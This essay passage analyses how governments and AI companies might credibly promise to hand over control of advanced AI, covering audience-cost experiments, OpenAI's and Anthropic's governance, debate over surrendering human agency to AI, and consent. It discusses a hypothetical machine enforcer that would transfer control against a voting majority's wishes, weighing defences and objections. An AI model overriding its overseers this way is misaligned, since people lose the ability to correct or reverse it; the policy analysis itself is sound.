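Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses by going back on a public commitment. According to *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding* (2016), survey experiments in the United States and elsewhere had found that voters tend to punish leaders who break foreign policy commitments. The paper treats it as an open question whether voters punish a leader more if the commitment was also legally binding. The answer matters for a promise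 to hand over power because a treaty takes more political effort than a speech.

Much of this research concerns threats, such as a vow to defend an ally. A promise to hand over power is an assurance, and there is less evidence on assurances. Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei (2025) to support the idea that audience costs can make assurances credible. But Takei tested how outsiders judge a country that breaks its word, not whether the country's own voters punish their leaders.

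In the experiment, 1,515 Americans read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also read that the build-up went against the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. For China, this extra information cut the share of respondents who would probably believe its future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the drop was 5 points, small enough to be chance. Reading about the earlier commitment didn't make respondents clearly less willing to work with either government.

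The most interesting result for a handover is that Americans seem to have been more forgiving when Japan broke its word than when China did. This may be because a stronger Japan looks useful to them. If people excuse an ally's breach because it helps them, they might excuse their own president's even more readily. This is a guess, because Americans also distrust China for many other reasons.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether voters punish their own leader for breaking a promise. Levy and colleagues (2015) found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, and Quek (2017) also found that citizens punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. But Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues and couldn't reproduce the result. Voters' reactions may depend on the year and the conflict.

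None of these experiments offered voters gains anywhere near those of a decisive strategic advantage. If a president lost 8 points of support for breaking the promise but gained 12 from the prosperity that followed, she would end up 4 points more popular. This is the situation in which Patell and Guest most doubt that voters would punish their leaders.

The public has a stronger motive to punish a president for breaking a promise to hand over power if she made that promise to them. A president who keeps control that was supposed to return to Congress has taken something from American voters, but if it was supposed to go to a council in which Americans hold a minority of votes, she can say that she saved it for them. Voters are therefore most likely to enforce a handover to a domestic institution such as Congress, which is the kind that does least to reassure foreigners.

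### What AI companies have promised

People may compare a promise to give up control of AI with earlier ones. One of the best known is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gave an example of when this might typically apply, which was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

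The promise in OpenAI's charter was very weak as a handover commitment. OpenAI itself would judge whether a competitor was safe enough and close enough to building AGI, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. It gave no outsider the authority to decide when the promise applied, and it set no penalty for breaking it.

OpenAI's structure was supposed to provide a firmer commitment. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it created a profit-making arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. An investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. The cap was effectively a promise to share the wealth if AI became enormously profitable.

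In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him but depended on employees who wanted him to stay.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business, arguing that it needed more money than investors would supply under the old terms. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. That October it completed a restructuring that removed the profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a right to more if the company's value rose enough, and the power to appoint the board.

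OpenAI changed its promise about wealth before anyone knew whether the profit caps would matter, and kept part of its promise about control after state officials intervened. Those officials had leverage because charity law gave them authority over the non-profit's assets, but nobody had comparable authority over the charter's sentence about assisting a competitor.

Anthropic has divided control differently, between a trust and its co-founders. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangement set out in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

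The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that holding company for 90 days. This resembles a self-enforcing term because it takes effect without a vote, but the founders can put it off for decades by staying. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. Anthropic can reasonably say the structure protects its mission from shareholders who want quick profits, but it isn't a promise to give control to the public, who elect neither the trustees nor the founders.

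Most poll respondents probably don't know these details, so the details may not explain the low trust in company leaders. They would matter more in a campaign over a centralized project, when opponents would have good reason to bring them up.

### When the enforcer looks like the new ruler

A different obstacle emerged in November 2026, when rival AI leaders publicly objected to the idea of people surrendering control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Dario Amodei's past remarks about handing safety-critical decisions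 to AI. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Leaders of competing companies had already publicly rejected the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called such a handover a "terrible idea".

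Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its original story.

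Some people in the industry seem resigned to losing control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that someone at a large AI lab told her permanent rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude a "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject it.

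A handover treaty moves power from some people to others, which is nearly the opposite of what Wang and Altman were condemning. But if a machine enforces the treaty, voters could easily confuse the two. A politician who opposed the treaty could quote Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who said during the same week that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

The objection is more than a confusion over words. Suppose voters change their minds about the handover, and in the fourth year of the interim period a party that campaigned on keeping the AI in national hands wins 55 percent of the vote. The enforcer, which is a machine, would still transfer control to the council in the fifth year, against the voters' wishes.

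Defenders can reply that constitutions also limit what a majority can do. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so 55 percent of voters can't abolish the courts. People bind themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later. Without an enforcer, leaders who stay in power might not hold another election.

That is a good defence of binding rules, but a weaker defence of having a machine enforce them. People interpret constitutions, and others can argue with those interpreters, replace them or refuse to help them. An enforcer that nobody could persuade would decide who controls the most powerful technology in the world, which looks much more like governing than like driving a car. Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and a jointly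 built army of robots would require something close to that sacrifice.

Disabling devices are easier to defend because they don't determine who rules. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted an off-switch, but they may have imagined their own government controlling it.

### Terms that reassure rivals and lose votes

A president negotiating a handover treaty would be bargaining with both Beijing and the Senate. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game. Only terms acceptable at both levels can become a treaty, and a government that wants to keep its word may still break it because its legislature won't approve what it signed.

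American treaties need the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. The earlier example of a rival facing a costly interim period gives the other threshold: it held back only if it put the chance of abuse at about 17 percent or less. With invented figures for each version of the treaty, the conflict looks like this:

| What the treaty offers the rival | Senators in favour | Chance of abuse, as the rival sees it |
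|---|---|---|
| A pledge of restraint | 75 | 30% |
| The pledge, with chips held abroad as a deposit | 70 | 22% |
| The pledge, with an off-switch in the rival's hands | 60 | 15% |
| The pledge, with off-switches on both countries' data centres | 68 | 15% |

The first two versions pass the Senate but don't prevent an attack, while the third would prevent one but fails in the Senate. Only the last version both prevents an attack and passes, because senators can tell voters that the rival has accepted the same limit. But a reciprocal deal won't always be possible. A rival that is far behind has less to put at risk, and senators may see little value in a switch for data centres that don't worry them.

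Other terms have the same drawback. A rival wants no exceptions for emergencies, but voters may ask why their country should disarm during one. Immunity could persuade leaders to leave but would anger people who think those leaders deserve prison. Washington's reluctance to give up its lead under Plan A comes from the same pressure.

Leaders have sometimes avoided public criticism by keeping a promise secret. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, John F. Kennedy's government privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, while publicly denying any trade. The United States removed them within about six months. Secrecy protected Kennedy from critics at home, but it meant that voters couldn't have punished him for breaking his word. A promise to hand over power can't work in secret, because several governments must hold keys and inspect equipment, and citizens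 can't consent to terms they haven't seen.

### Consent to a promise nobody can check

If the treaty passed and 60 percent of voters told pollsters they approved, the project would have what social scientists call perceived legitimacy. That approval wouldn't show that its leaders have a right to run it, because a government could win the same 60 percent with a false promise and a good advertising campaign.

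Fraud ordinarily invalidates consent. If leaders never meant to hand over power, or knew that the off-switches didn't work, the public's approval gives them no right to rule. An honest promise that later fails is harder to judge. Voters who accepted a known risk of failure arguably consented to starting the project, but they didn't consent to its leaders staying in power.

People give valid consent to things they can't check personally. A patient can't test a surgeon's skill, but she can rely on licensing exams, ask another doctor and sue if the surgeon lied. Ordinary voters could likewise consent without understanding secret sharing or reading an AI's weights, but they would need experts who could examine the enforcer, didn't owe their jobs to the project, and were free to announce that the enforcer had failed.

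The surveys suggest who those experts might be. In the 2025 survey, people ranked international scientific organizations first among those who should decide on advanced AI, with national regulators close behind. But about one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. An inspection report wouldn't reassure them, and they could decide a close vote.

If no independent expert can tell whether the promise will be kept, the public is consenting to a gamble. That consent can still be legitimate if the government describes the plan as a gamble, gives an honest estimate of the odds and offers a real alternative, such as a slower programme or a halt. But the government can't legitimately ask people to approve a guaranteed handover when the guarantee depends on an AI whose behaviour its own developers can't reliably predict.

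The public also has to be able to withdraw its consent. In 1748, David Hume objected to the idea that people accept a government just by continuing to live under it. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Citizens might be in that position by the fifth year of an AI monopoly, when they had lost most of their leverage.

The project could ask for consent in stages instead. Before each much larger training run, inspectors would publish their findings and the legislature would vote again, with a no vote automatically cancelling the run. Each vote would come while refusal still had an effect, and legislators would know more than they did at the beginning. Staged consent would slow the project and give a well-organized minority repeated chances to stop it. It would also leave most of the world's population living under the project's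 power without a vote at any stage.
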